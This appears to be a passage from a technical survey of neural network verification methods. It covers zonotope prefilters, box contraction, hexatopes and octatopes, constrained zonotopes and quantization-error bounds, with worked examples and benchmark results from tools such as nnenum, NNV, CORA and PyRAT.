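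## Using a zonotope to avoid linear programs on a star set

The exact algorithm must determine the sign of every unit's input on every part of the set. A network can split the set into hundreds of thousands of parts, and each check on a star set requires solving up to two linear programs. In *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak (2020) reports that the program at first spent most of its time making unnecessary copies of sets and, after those were removed, solving linear programs.

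A zonotope's range formula takes much less computation than a linear program, but a zonotope cannot represent most cuts. Bak and colleagues therefore use both formats in their verifier, nnenum, which pairs each star set with a zonotope that encloses it. The verifier first bounds a unit by applying the formula to the zonotope, and it solves a linear program on the star set only if the formula does not determine the unit's sign. They call this step a prefilter.

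### The prefilter

The zonotope has the same centre c and generators G as the star set, but its coefficients range over a box B that contains the star set's predicate P. The verifier stores c and G once, so the zonotope adds only two numbers per coefficient, or ten in all for an ACAS Xu network.

If the input region is a box, B and P start out equal. For any other polytope, the verifier first solves two linear programs per coefficient to find the smallest box around it. Applying an affine layer or setting a unit to zero changes c and G for both sets at once. A cut adds a constraint to P and leaves B unchanged.

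The prefilter cannot change the verifier's answer. B contains P at the start. Affine maps and setting a unit to zero change neither set, and a cut removes points only from P, so B always contains P. The zonotope therefore contains the star set, and the range that the formula gives for a unit contains the unit's true range. If the formula's lower bound is zero or more, the true lower bound is too, and solving a linear program would also have shown that the unit is on. The same reasoning applies to a unit that is off. If the formula's range includes both signs, the verifier solves the linear program as before. It therefore makes the same decision at every unit and ends with the same cells.

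Suppose, for example, that the small network had a second hidden layer with two units, whose inputs are y + 3 and y + 1. In the cell where both original units are on, y = 2α₁. B is still the square with both coefficients between −1 and 1, so the formula gives bounds of −2 and 2 for y. The input y + 3 is then between 1 and 5, so this unit is on and no linear program is needed. For y + 1 the bounds are −1 and 3, so the sign is undetermined. A linear program on the star set finds a minimum of 1, so this unit is on too. The loose box made this linear program necessary but did not cause an error.

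Other verifiers use the same idea. *NNV* (2020) reports that the tool of that name reduces the number of linear programs by estimating every unit's range from the ranges of the coefficients alone. Ladner and colleagues list zonotope prefiltering among the stages that NNV still used in the 2026 competition.

### A stored sample point

When the formula doesn't determine the sign of a unit's input, the verifier can usually solve one linear program instead of two. It stores one point of the set and passes it through the network along with the set. If the unit's input is positive at this point, the maximum must also be positive, so the verifier computes only the minimum. The unit is on if the minimum is zero or more, and unstable otherwise. If the input is negative at the sample point, the verifier computes only the maximum. It needs both linear programs only when the sample value is exactly zero.

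After a split, each part needs its own sample point. One part keeps the old point, and the other takes the linear program's optimal point, because the opposite sign occurs there.

If the sample point in the small network is the input (0.5, 0.2), then z₁ = 0.7 there, so the verifier only has to minimise z₁. The minimum is −2, at (−1, −1), so the unit is unstable. The input (0.5, 0.2) remains the sample point for the part with z₁ ≥ 0, and (−1, −1) becomes the sample point for the part with z₁ ≤ 0. The centre of the input square would have been a poor choice because z₁ and z₂ are both zero there.

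### Bounding a whole layer before splitting

The verifier can check each unit just before applying ReLU to it, or it can bound all the units of a layer before cutting the set. Suppose a layer has three unstable units followed by a stable one. A verifier that checks units one at a time may have cut the set into eight parts by the time it reaches the stable unit, and it must check that unit on each part. If it bounds the whole layer first, it checks the stable unit only once. One check is enough because cutting a set can only narrow a unit's range, so a unit that is stable on the whole set is stable on every part.

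The method requires extra computation for unstable units because the verifier bounds them once on the whole set and again on each part. It must also store the bounds and copy them at every split. After each cut, the verifier recomputes the ranges of the remaining unstable units, so it does not create empty parts.

### Contracting the box

As cuts accumulate, P shrinks but B stays the same, so the formula's ranges become too wide. More and more of them include zero, and the verifier again has to solve a linear program for almost every unit. To counter this, contraction shrinks B after each cut while keeping every point of P inside it. Bak and colleagues tried two ways of contracting B.

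The cheap way looks only at the new inequality, f·α ≤ g. The verifier starts at the corner of B where f·α is smallest, which has each coefficient at its lower end if fᵢ is positive and at its upper end if fᵢ is negative. The slack s is g minus the value of f·α at this corner. If s is negative, no point of B satisfies the inequality. Otherwise, moving αᵢ away from the corner uses up |fᵢ| of slack per unit of distance, so αᵢ can move at most

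s/|fᵢ|.

If this is less than the length of the interval for αᵢ, the verifier shortens the interval to match.

For example, let z = 2α₁ + α₂ + 1, with α₁ and α₂ both between −1 and 1, and keep the part with z ≤ 0, which means 2α₁ + α₂ ≤ −1. The left-hand side is smallest at the corner (−1, −1), where it equals −3, so the slack is 2. From that corner, α₁ can increase by at most 2/2 = 1, which shortens its interval to [−1, 0]. The other coefficient, α₂, can increase by 2, the full length of its interval, so its interval is unchanged. The new box has half the area of the old one.

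The slower method uses every inequality in P. The verifier minimises and maximises each of the m coefficients over P, which takes 2m linear programs and gives the smallest box that contains P.

In the small network's cell where both units are on, the two cuts have added α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 and α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0. Taken alone, the first inequality allows α₁ = −1 when α₂ = 1, and the second allows it when α₂ = −1. Neither excludes an endpoint of either interval, so the faster method leaves B as the full square. Together they require α₁ ≥ 0, so solving the linear programs shortens the interval for α₁ to [0, 1]. The formula's range for y = 2α₁ then tightens from [−2, 2] to [0, 2], which is exact, and the unit with input y + 1 no longer needs a linear program.

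One can work out when the cheap method succeeds. Over the box, the range of f·α has length

|f₁|w₁ + … + |fₘ|wₘ,

where wᵢ is the length of the interval for αᵢ. The slack is the length of the part of this range that the cut keeps. The interval for αᵢ therefore shrinks only if the cut keeps less than |fᵢ|wᵢ, which is that coefficient's own contribution to the range. In the small network, each coefficient contributes half, and the cut at zero keeps exactly half, so nothing shrinks. With five coefficients, at least one always contributes a fifth or more, so any cut that keeps less than a fifth of the range shrinks the box. If 784 pixels contribute equally, a cut has to keep less than 1/784 of the range to have any effect.

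### The speed results of 2020

Bak and colleagues added the optimizations step by step and ran each version on their 180 ACAS Xu instances, with a ten-minute limit per instance. The following table gives the number of instances solved, counted from their results, and the times in seconds for three of the instances. All versions use depth-first search, and all but the last use a single thread.

| Version | Solved | Property 1, network 1-1 | Property 3, network 1-1 | Property 3, network 1-4 |
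|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two linear programs per unit | 131 | 399 | 232 | 40 |
| Sample point | 147 | 166 | 116 | 19 |
| Sample point and zonotope | 147 | 159 | 80 | 6 |
| Whole layer bounded first | 152 | 129 | 58 | 5 |
| Contraction by linear programs | 157 | 65 | 103 | 7 |
| Contraction by one inequality | 166 | 50 | 58 | 5 |
| The same with 12 threads | 180 | 10 | 12 | 2 |

Bak and colleagues report that the verifier solved about 145 instances with the zonotope and sample point, and just as many with the sample point alone. Adding the zonotope sped up the easier instances, such as property 3 on network 1-4, but made little difference to the long ones, where many cuts had left the zonotope too loose. It helped with those only when the verifier also contracted it. On property 1 for network 1-1, contracting the zonotope using one inequality reduced the time from 129 to 50 seconds.

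Contracting the box by simple arithmetic was at least as fast as contracting it by linear programs on every instance that either method solved. On property 3 for network 1-1, contracting by linear programs took almost twice as long as not contracting at all. With five coefficients, this method solves ten linear programs on each part after each split. An undecided unit usually needs only one, so the tighter box has to avoid at least ten later linear programs per part to make up for the time spent. The arithmetic method needs only a few operations per coefficient, and with so few coefficients it often shrinks the box. Bak and colleagues expect both methods to take longer with more inputs, especially the one that uses linear programs.

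Running on 12 threads brought the last 14 instances under the limit. Each thread has its own queue of sets, and when one runs out, the others pass it some of theirs, which keeps many cores busy. Property 2 on network 4-2 has 484,555 paths and took about 11 minutes on one thread and about 15 seconds on a server with 48 cores.

The largest speedup over the original star-set code, NNV, was on property 9, where nnenum took 88 seconds and NNV's exact method took 12,576, about 143 times as long. Both went through the same 338,600 paths. Avoiding linear programs accounts for only part of the speedup, because the two programs are separate implementations in different languages and nnenum ran on 12 threads. On one thread, the savings in the table made nnenum about eight times faster on property 1 for network 1-1.

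With the speedup, exact enumeration was faster on property 9 than two verifiers that over-approximate and then refine. ERAN took 318 seconds and Neurify took 393, far less than NNV but more than nnenum.

However, avoiding linear programs speeds up each path without reducing the number of paths. This limitation matters most for property 1, which even a crude over-approximation can prove. The slowest of the 180 instances was property 1 on network 4-6, which took nnenum 408 seconds and Neurify 22.

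### Keeping the linear programs small

Linear programs also get slower as the number of inputs grows. Teuber and colleagues reused the prefilter to compare pairs of networks, and their solver took about ten times as long per problem on digit classifiers with 64 inputs as on ACAS Xu networks with five. They suspect the number of inputs was the cause, since the number of constraints could not explain the difference.

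Their verifier over-approximates some units with parallelograms and splits others. Each parallelogram adds a coefficient, which would normally add a variable to every later linear program. To prevent this, they use the zonotope formula to remove the added coefficients from each new inequality. Suppose that a cut requires

f·α + k·β ≤ g,

where α contains the input coefficients and β contains the added ones, each between −1 and 1. The smallest possible value of k·β is minus the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so every allowed point also satisfies

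f·α ≤ g + |k₁| + |k₂| + ….

The verifier puts this weaker inequality into the linear program, which then keeps one variable per input. The resulting set may be slightly too large but is never too small. Using the weaker inequality reduced the total time over nine pairs of networks from 2,489 to 1,631 seconds.

Over-approximating before splitting does not always save time. *nnenum* (2021), which describes a later version of the tool, reports that the classic approach of over-approximating first and refining where necessary slowed verification because the errors cascaded through the network. The combination saved time only after further optimisations to the tool.

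### Doing without linear programs on a GPU

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, remove the added coefficients in the same way, but they apply the step to the unsafe region and solve no linear programs. The title refers to a zonotope as the projection, or shadow, of a cube of coefficients. A network changes the projection but not the cube, so a constraint on the output also constrains the input.

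The verifier first passes a zonotope through the whole network, using one parallelogram for each unstable unit. The output has the form

y = c + Gα + Eβ,

where α again contains the input coefficients and β the added ones. If the unsafe region is Ay ≤ b, every unsafe input must satisfy

(AG)α ≤ b − Ac + r,

where each entry of r is the sum of the absolute values in one row of AE. The verifier computes a box around the coefficients that satisfy these inequalities. It has already proved that all the inputs outside this box are safe, so it passes only the smaller box through the network again.

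This is enough to prove the small network safe. The zonotope gave y = 1 + α₁ + ½α₃ + ½α₄, and an output of 2.5 or more is unsafe. The last two terms add at most 1, so an unsafe input must have α₁ ≥ ½. With x₁ between ½ and 1 and x₂ still between −1 and 1, both hidden units range from −½ to 2. The parallelograms are now narrower, and the formula gives

y = 0.4 + 1.6x₁ + 0.2β₁ + 0.2β₂,

which is at most 2.4. Without refinement, both the parallelogram and the triangle gave an upper bound of 3. Here the verifier succeeds after two passes, with no split and no linear program.

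To find the new box, the verifier uses each inequality to compute a limit on each coefficient, setting every other coefficient to the end of its interval that restricts this one least, and then keeps the tightest limit. For a single inequality, this gives the same box as the fast contraction in nnenum. Koller and colleagues compute the limits for all inequalities and coefficients at once with matrix operations, and the verifier can repeat the calculation from the smaller box. The method cannot combine inequalities the way a linear program can, so on the triangle where both hidden units are on, it leaves α₁ between −1 and 1 however often the verifier repeats it.

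If a set still overlaps the unsafe region, the verifier tries to find a counterexample. It takes the coefficients of an extreme point of the output zonotope and runs the network on the corresponding input. If the resulting output is safe, the verifier splits the set, either at the midpoint of an input's range or where a unit's input is zero, and refines the parts. To save memory, it keeps only a box for each part and discards any links between coefficients, whereas nnenum always keeps the exact predicate. Because every step is a matrix operation, a GPU can process more than a thousand parts at once.

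Koller and colleagues tested how much precision they lose by avoiding linear programs. On property 1 for all 45 ACAS Xu networks, they compared their fast bounds with exact ones from linear programs. The fast version took 1.0 seconds on average and the exact version 823 seconds, while the average number of subproblems was almost the same, at 277.6 and 277.0. This is stronger evidence for fast contraction than the 2020 results, but it comes from a single property, on which even loose sets do well.

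The effect of refining the input varies by benchmark. On the full ACAS Xu benchmark, it reduced the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652 and the longest time from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds, although the average time rose from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds. On a benchmark of image classifiers, it raised the share of instances decided from 40% to 81% by finding more counterexamples, while the number of proofs stayed at 18. On a benchmark of networks with two inputs, it removed few subproblems and raised the average time from 19 to 36 seconds.

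On ACAS Xu, the GPU cut the longest time per instance by more than the refinement did. A CPU handling one subproblem at a time took up to 40.1 seconds, while the GPU handling 1,024 at a time took up to 6.9 seconds.

Koller and colleagues also compared the results of their program, part of the toolbox CORA, with those of the 2024 verification competition. They ran it on a laptop, whereas the competition used servers with larger GPUs. CORA matched the best tool on four of eight benchmarks. On ACAS Xu, it decided 185 of the 186 instances, as many as nnenum. On the image classifiers, CORA proved 18 properties and found 128 counterexamples, while nnenum proved 20 and found 6. In the 2026 competition, CORA placed sixth of 13 tools and nnenum 11th, according to Ladner and colleagues.

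## Constraints between intervals and general polytopes

A zonotope limits each coefficient separately, while a star set allows any linear inequality among the coefficients. Some useful predicates fall between these extremes. Bak and colleagues proposed two in 2024, hoping for a prefilter that is tighter than a zonotope but takes less computation than a general linear program.

A hexatope is a star set whose predicate can bound the difference of two coefficients, αᵢ − αⱼ ≤ b. An octatope can also bound sums, so its inequalities have the form ±αᵢ ± αⱼ ≤ b. Both also need bounds on single coefficients. With two coefficients, bounds on α₁, α₂ and α₁ − α₂ describe a polygon with up to six sides. Adding bounds on α₁ + α₂ raises the maximum to eight, which explains the names.

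| Format | Inequalities allowed | Most needed for m coefficients | For m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | bounds on one coefficient | 2m | 10 |
| Hexatope | also differences of two | m(m + 1) | 30 |
| Octatope | also sums of two | 2m² | 50 |
| Star set | any linear inequality | no limit | no limit |

An affine layer changes only the centre and generators, so it maps hexatopes to hexatopes and octatopes to octatopes without error.

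### The triangle cell again

In the small network, both hidden units are on in the cell where

α₁ ≤ 1, α₂ − α₁ ≤ 0 and −α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0.

An octatope can store all three inequalities, so it represents the triangle exactly. A hexatope cannot store the last one, which limits a sum. The smallest hexatope around the triangle has 0 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ α₁. Its area is 1.5, compared with 1 for the triangle and 2 for the box of a fully contracted zonotope. The three formats give these lower bounds:

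| Format | α₁ + α₂ | α₁ − α₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Octatope | 0 | 0 |
| Hexatope | −1 | 0 |
| Contracted zonotope | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the network had a second hidden layer with two units, whose inputs are h₁ + ½ and h₂ + ½. On this cell h₁ = α₁ + α₂ and h₂ = α₁ − α₂, so both units are on. The verifier could prove this for both units using the octatope, but only for the unit with input h₂ + ½ using the hexatope. The zonotope isn't enough to prove it for either unit, so the verifier would have to solve a linear program for each. Reversing the sign of α₂ and of its generator would swap the sum and the difference, but the hexatope would still be enough for only one unit.

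With other generators, a hexatope can represent the triangle exactly. The triangle consists of the points

β₁(0, 2) + β₂(1, −1) with 0 ≤ β₁ ≤ β₂ ≤ 1,

and these conditions limit only single coefficients and a difference. The same construction turns any polytope into a hexatope with one generator fewer than the polytope has corners. Hexatopes are therefore less expressive than octatopes or star sets only when the generators are fixed. In a prefilter they are fixed, because it shares them with the star set.

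The cuts in the triangle cell suit an octatope because the small network's weights are all 1 or −1, but trained networks have arbitrary weights. For example, cutting the square at 2α₁ + α₂ ≤ −1 leaves a triangle of area 1. The smallest hexatope around it is the contracted box, with area 2. The smallest octatope also has α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, which reduces the area to 1.5. Octatopes therefore need contraction after most cuts, as zonotopes do. To find the tightest octatope, the verifier maximises every allowed sum, difference and single coefficient over the old predicate and the new inequality together. Each maximisation is a general linear program because the new inequality does not have the special form.

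### Finding bounds with minimum-cost flow

The verifier finds a unit's upper bound over a hexatope by maximising w·α, where wᵢ is again the dot product of the direction with generator i. The dual of this linear program is a minimum-cost flow problem, which means finding the cheapest way to ship goods along one-way routes.

The verifier builds a graph with a node for each coefficient. For each inequality αᵢ − αⱼ ≤ b, it adds an edge from node j to node i with unlimited capacity and a cost of b per unit of flow. The flow into node i minus the flow out must equal wᵢ. The flows are the dual multipliers, and their total cost is the upper bound they give, so the minimum-cost flow gives the maximum.

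Bounds on single coefficients need an extra node, node 0, for a coefficient α₀ fixed at zero. The bound αᵢ ≤ u becomes αᵢ − α₀ ≤ u, a route from node 0 to node i with weight u. The bound αᵢ ≥ l becomes a route from node i to node 0 with weight −l. Node 0 supplies the other nodes' total shortfall or absorbs their total surplus.

In their paper, Bak and colleagues instead define hexatopes by differences alone and add an edge of weight zero from node 0 to every other node. Differences alone cannot bound the coefficients, because adding the same number to all of them leaves every difference unchanged. A zero-weight edge from node 0 also imposes the constraint αᵢ ≤ 0. On the triangle cell, this would give α₁ a maximum of 0 instead of 1, and a verifier could wrongly conclude that a unit is always off. The zero-weight edges come from a textbook method that only looks for some solution to the inequalities,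 where they do no harm. *A New Numerical Abstract Domain Based on Difference-Bound Matrices* describes an earlier format for analysing programs that includes single-variable bounds alongside the differences.

On the hexatope around the triangle, the minimum of α₁ − α₂ is minus the maximum of α₂ − α₁, so one unit must flow from node 1 to node 2. The direct route has cost 0, because α₂ − α₁ ≤ 0. The detour through node 0 has cost 1, because α₁ ≥ 0 and α₂ ≤ 1. The lower cost is 0, so the minimum is 0. A zonotope has only routes to and from node 0, so the unit must take the detour and the minimum is −1. For the minimum of α₁ + α₂, nodes 1 and 2 each send a unit to node 0, at costs of 0 and 1, which gives −1.

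Sums do not fit into such a network directly. For an octatope, the verifier first replaces each αᵢ with two variables, pᵢ for αᵢ and nᵢ for −αᵢ. The inequality αᵢ + αⱼ ≤ b becomes two differences,

pᵢ − nⱼ ≤ b and pⱼ − nᵢ ≤ b,

and αᵢ − αⱼ ≤ b becomes pᵢ − pⱼ ≤ b and nⱼ − nᵢ ≤ b. A single bound αᵢ ≤ b becomes pᵢ − nᵢ ≤ 2b, so this network needs no node 0. Nothing forces nᵢ to equal −pᵢ, but the values αᵢ = (pᵢ − nᵢ)/2 always satisfy the original inequalities. For a sum or difference of two coefficients, averaging its two copies gives back the original inequality.

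Minimising α₁ + α₂ on the triangle means sending half a unit from each of p₁ and p₂, and half a unit to each of n₁ and n₂. The inequality −α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 provides routes of zero weight from p₁ to n₂ and from p₂ to n₁. The total weight is therefore 0, which is the exact minimum.

The predicate is empty exactly when the graph has a cycle with negative total weight. Adding the inequalities around a negative cycle gives a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. Checking for such a cycle takes time proportional to the number of generators times the number of inequalities.

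Flow problems had a theoretical advantage over general linear programs in 2024, but the strongly polynomial algorithm of November 2026 removed it. Bak and colleagues give the Out-of-Kilter algorithm as an example of a strongly polynomial method, but the running time they state for it grows with the largest demand at a node, so it depends on the size of the numbers in w. Other flow algorithms avoid this dependence. The practical argument for flow is the speed of network simplex, a version of the simplex method specialised for flow problems. A textbook cited by Bak and colleagues describes it as 200 to 300 times faster than ordinary simplex.

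### The linear-program counts of 2024

Bak and colleagues tested the formats as prefilters for exact enumeration on seven ACAS Xu cases from properties 3 and 4. They mostly counted linear programs instead of measuring time, because time also depends on the code and the solver. These are the counts for property 3 on network 1-6, with the totals added:

| Prefilter | For unit bounds | For contraction | Total |
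|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91,762 | 0 | 91,762 |
| Zonotope, never contracted | 11,152 | 0 | 11,152 |
| Zonotope, contracted | 3,382 | 12,765 | 16,147 |
| Hexatope | 2,635 | 38,400 | 41,035 |
| Octatope | 2,571 | 115,200 | 117,771 |

No prefilter could have avoided 1,886 of the linear programs for unit bounds, because in those cases the unit's input really could take either sign. Excluding these, the contracted zonotope left 1,496 avoidable programs, the hexatope 749 and the octatope 685. Adding difference constraints halved the number of avoidable programs, while adding sums had little further effect.

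The hexatope and octatope saved few linear programs compared with the number needed to contract them. The hexatope avoided 747 linear programs that the contracted zonotope needed, but its contraction took 25,635 more. The octatope avoided another 64, but its contraction took a further 76,800. The uncontracted zonotope had the lowest total in all seven cases. Compared with using no prefilter, the octatope needed more linear programs in all seven cases, while the hexatope needed fewer in six.

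Some of the linear programs solved during contraction look avoidable. With five coefficients, the counts correspond to about 10 linear programs per contraction for the zonotope, 30 for the hexatope and 90 for the octatope. A hexatope with single-coefficient bounds has 30 inequalities, so the implementation evidently included the bounds missing from the printed definition. An octatope has only 50 different inequalities, but its doubled network has ten variables and therefore 90 differences. The implementation probably solved every problem for a sum or difference of two coefficients twice. Without the duplicates, the octatope's contraction would have taken about 64,000 linear programs.

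The program also stored a witness point for each inequality, a point of the star set on that inequality's boundary. The program was meant to solve a new linear program only when a cut removed the witness. But almost all the hexatope and octatope counts are exact multiples of 30 and 90, which suggests that it solved every problem again each time.

The comparison omits nnenum's fast contraction by one inequality, the natural competitor for a new prefilter. With that contraction, the verifier would have needed between 3,382 and 11,152 linear programs on this case if the boxes were no tighter than the fully contracted ones.

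Bak and colleagues also timed the flow method on property 4 and network 2-7, where the verifier optimised over the octatope 38,748 times. Gurobi, a commercial linear-program solver, took 0.17 milliseconds per call on average. The network simplex code in networkx, a Python library, took 1.9 milliseconds, about 11 times as long, and failed on about 0.65% of calls because of numerical problems. When a call fails, the verifier can still solve the star set's linear program, so a failure slows verification but does not make the answer wrong.

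These times are weak evidence about the potential of flow algorithms, because they compare a highly optimised commercial solver with a much less optimised library. But even a very fast flow solver would not make contraction faster, since contraction requires solving general linear programs. Bak and colleagues acknowledge that an overall speedup would require better contraction methods as well as better flow solvers. Their counts show that linking pairs of coefficients makes the prefilter tighter on networks with five inputs, but not that it makes verification faster. With 784 inputs, a full octatope predicate would have more than 1.2 million inequalities.

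### Constrained zonotopes

A constrained zonotope keeps every coefficient between −1 and 1 and adds linear constraints on the coefficients. Scott, Raimondo and colleagues introduced the format in *Constrained zonotopes* (2016) for estimating the state of a control system and detecting faults. Each new measurement rules out some possible states, so the program has to intersect sets repeatedly, and ordinary zonotopes cannot represent these intersections exactly.

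Scott and colleagues wrote the added constraints as equations, Aα = b. Some later work on neural networks uses inequalities instead, including that of Koller and colleagues, who point out that the two forms are equivalent. One can write an equation as two opposite inequalities. In the other direction, each inequality needs an extra coefficient with a zero generator. On the input square, for example, α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 becomes

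α₁ + α₂ = 1 + α₃,

with α₃ between −1 and 1. The right-hand side then covers every value from 0 to 2, the largest value that α₁ + α₂ can take.

Constrained zonotopes and star sets with polytope predicates describe the same sets. A constrained zonotope is a star set because its interval bounds are linear inequalities. Conversely, a polytope predicate gives each coefficient of a star set a finite range, which the verifier can rescale to [−1, 1] while keeping the other inequalities. Scott and colleagues prove that constrained zonotopes are exactly the bounded convex polytopes. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*, call them a special case of star sets. This is true under the original definition of star sets, which also allows curved and unbounded predicates.

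A constrained zonotope can also exactly represent the triangle that a star set uses for an unstable ReLU unit. The verifier starts with the parallelogram h = λz + μ + μβ and adds the constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. Because β ≤ 1, h is at most λz + 2μ = λ(z − l), which is the triangle's top edge. The parallelogram's lower bound, h ≥ λz, becomes redundant because λz lies between 0 and z.

In the small network, λ and μ are both ½, and the two constraints for the unit with input z₁ combine to

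α₃ ≥ |α₁ + α₂| − 1.

With the matching constraint on α₄, the output range shrinks from the plain zonotope's [−1, 3] to the star set's [0, 3].

The choice between equations and inequalities affects how many coefficients and constraints the set needs. Zhang and Xu's version with equations adds four coefficients and three equations per unstable unit, while the version with inequalities adds one coefficient and two inequalities. If all 300 units of an ACAS Xu network were unstable, the first would have 1,205 coefficients and 900 equations, and the second would have 305 coefficients and 600 inequalities besides the interval bounds.

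Keeping the interval bounds separate also gives the verifier a cheap formula to fall back on. The verifier in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* uses this to compute bounds without a linear-program solver. Write the added constraints as aₖ·α + bₖ ≥ 0, choose a multiplier tₖ ≥ 0 for each, and let

r = w − t₁a₁ − t₂a₂ − ….

Then every allowed α satisfies

w·α ≥ −(|r₁| + … + |rₘ|) − (t₁b₁ + t₂b₂ + …).

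The first bracket is the zonotope formula applied to r, and the second accounts for the added constraints. If all multipliers are zero, the result is the plain zonotope bound. PyRAT raises the bound by gradient ascent, repeatedly moving the multipliers in the direction that increases it fastest. As with other dual methods, the bound is still valid if the ascent stops early.

On the triangle cell, the added constraints are α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 and α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0. For the output y = 2α₁, the lower bound is −2 when both multipliers are 0, −1 when both are ½, and 0, the exact minimum, when both are 1.

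PyRAT came second in the 2024 verification competition. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), PyRAT entered every benchmark the following year, choosing among several zonotope formats to suit each one. Its ranking therefore does not measure how much constrained zonotopes contributed.

### Bounding quantization error

Quantization replaces a network's weights and intermediate values with low-precision integers, which reduces the resources needed to run the network but changes its outputs. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) uses zonotopes and constrained zonotopes to bound how much the outputs change over a region of inputs.

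In the quantized network, each hidden unit rounds its input to the nearest integer and then clips the result to between 0 and some maximum. The verifier covers this staircase-shaped graph with a slanted band, using one added coefficient for rounding and clipping together. The constrained version also requires the output to stay between the lowest and highest values the unit can output. For example, if a unit's input z ranges from −2.5 to 2 and the maximum output is above 2, the unit can output only 0, 1 or 2. The band runs from ½z − ¼ to ½z + 1¼, so it allows values from −1.5 to 2.25. The two constraints narrow this to the range from 0 to 2.

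The verifier passes one set through the original network and another through the quantized one, then subtracts the results. For constrained zonotopes, it solves two linear programs, each with up to 610 coefficients, for each of the five ACAS Xu outputs. If a linear program takes longer than two seconds, the verifier uses the plain zonotope bound instead.

Debbas and colleagues tested ten ACAS Xu networks, each quantized to 6, 8 and 10 bits, with five sizes of input region around a single point. In a region of size r, each input can change by up to r/256. They compared their methods with the symbolic mode of QEBVerif, an existing verifier for quantization error. The table gives the average width of the error intervals, with the average time in milliseconds in brackets.

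| Region size r | Zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, symbolic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 (1) | 1.4 (94) | 8.5 (422) |
| 6 | 7.7 (1) | 4.7 (170) | 14.9 (485) |
| 13 | 175.0 (3) | 111.9 (413) | 74.0 (611) |
| 19 | 512.2 (1) | 326.5 (541) | 194.4 (641) |
| 26 | 1,108.4 (3) | 705.6 (691) | 435.0 (660) |

Adding constraints narrowed the zonotope's intervals by 36% to 39% at every region size, but the computation took roughly 100 to 500 times as long. Constrained zonotopes were tighter than QEBVerif on average for the two smallest regions and looser for the other three. The advantage on small regions came mainly from coarse quantization. At r = 6 with 6 bits, the interval widths were 5.1 for constrained zonotopes and 34.3 for QEBVerif. With 10 bits, QEBVerif was slightly tighter, at 2.8 compared with 3.7.

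Using up to four constraints per rounding unit instead of two narrowed the intervals by less than 0.6%. The version with two took 35% to 46% less time.

The intervals are wide on larger regions partly because the verifier uses the added constraints only at the outputs. It finds the ranges of hidden units with the plain zonotope formula, so the constraints cannot narrow the bands in later layers. At r = 19, both zonotope methods gave widths that varied by less than 0.3% across 6, 8 and 10 bits, although finer quantization should reduce the error. Most of the width there probably comes from over-approximating the two networks separately, which adds errors that cannot cancel in the subtraction. Giving both networks the same input coefficients did not help, as the average width over all 150 tests was 361.2 with shared coefficients and 361.1 without.

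## Checking the property and guarding against numerical error

After the last layer, the verifier has one or more output sets and must compare each with the unsafe region. If that region is a single half-space, a·y ≥ b, each set needs only one optimisation. The verifier maximises a·y over the set, using a formula for a zonotope or a linear program for a star set, and checks that the maximum is below b.

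A robustness problem requires one such optimisation for each wrong label. The verifier maximises the wrong label's score minus the correct label's score, rather than comparing their separate ranges, because both scores depend on the same coefficients. Suppose the correct score is 3 + 2α₁ and the wrong one is 1 + 2α₁, with α₁ between −1 and 1. Their ranges, [1, 5] and [−1, 3], overlap, but the difference is always −2, so the wrong label never scores higher.

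An unsafe region defined by several inequalities, Ay ≤ b, takes more work because a single output must satisfy all of them. The verifier adds the inequalities to the predicate, as it does with a cut, and solves a linear program to check whether any α satisfies them all. Even a zonotope needs a linear program, because the new inequalities link its coefficients.

Koller and colleagues avoid the linear program by testing each inequality separately. For each row Aᵢ, the zonotope formula gives the minimum of Aᵢy. If that minimum is above bᵢ, no output satisfies the inequality, and therefore no output is unsafe. This test is sound, but it can fail to prove that a safe network is safe. Suppose that the small network ended after its first layer, with output (z₁, z₂), and that an output was unsafe if z₁ and z₂ were both at least 1.5. Each can reach 2, so neither inequality alone proves safety. But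 an unsafe output would need z₁ + z₂ ≥ 3, and the formula gives a maximum of 2 for z₁ + z₂, so the network is safe.

If a zonotope and an unsafe polytope do not overlap, a proof of this kind always exists. By linear programming duality, some combination of the unsafe inequalities with nonnegative multipliers gives a half-space that the zonotope does not touch. The multipliers can be found with a linear program and then checked using only the formula.

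### Three properties of the small network

The verifier computes one of three output ranges for the small network, depending on how it handles the ReLU units. The following table shows which of three requirements each range is enough to prove.

| Requirement | Zonotope (−1 to 3) | Single star set (0 to 3) | Exact splitting (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 3.5 | proved | proved | proved |
| y ≥ −0.5 | undecided | proved | proved |
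| y < 2.5 | undecided | undecided | proved |

*NNV* reports a similar pattern for property 3 on all 45 ACAS Xu networks. The zonotope method decided the property for two networks in a total of 3 seconds, the single star set for 29 in 52 seconds, and exact splitting for all 45 in 1,371 seconds. The zonotope method succeeded on a larger share in the 2019 comparison, where it proved four of 11 cases of this property, so the two tests probably used different implementations or input regions.

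### False counterexamples

When an over-approximation overlaps the unsafe region, the verifier can test whether a point in the overlap leads to a real counterexample. On the single star set, the maximum of y is 3, at α = (1, 0, 1.5, 1.5). To test this point, the verifier drops the two coefficients it added for the ReLU units and uses the other two, with the input set's centre and generators, to compute the input (1, 0). For this input, both hidden units receive and return 1, so the network outputs 2. Since 2 is below 2.5, the counterexample is false.

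If outputs of 1.5 or more were unsafe, the same input would be a real counterexample even though the predicted output of 3 is wrong, because only the output of the actual run matters.

A zonotope yields a candidate without a linear program, because the range formula sets each coefficient to 1 or −1. Koller and colleagues compute one candidate for each inequality of the unsafe region, but their printed formula appears to lack a minus sign. They write the region as Ay ≤ b, so the candidate should make Aᵢy small, but the printed signs make it large. In the small network, the unsafe region is −y ≤ −2.5, or y ≥ 2.5. The printed formula gives the input (−1, 0) and a predicted output of −1, which is as far from the unsafe region as possible. With the minus sign, it gives (1, 0) and a predicted output of 3. The printed formula cannot cause a wrong answer, because the verifier still runs the network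 on the candidate, but a program that uses it could miss real counterexamples.

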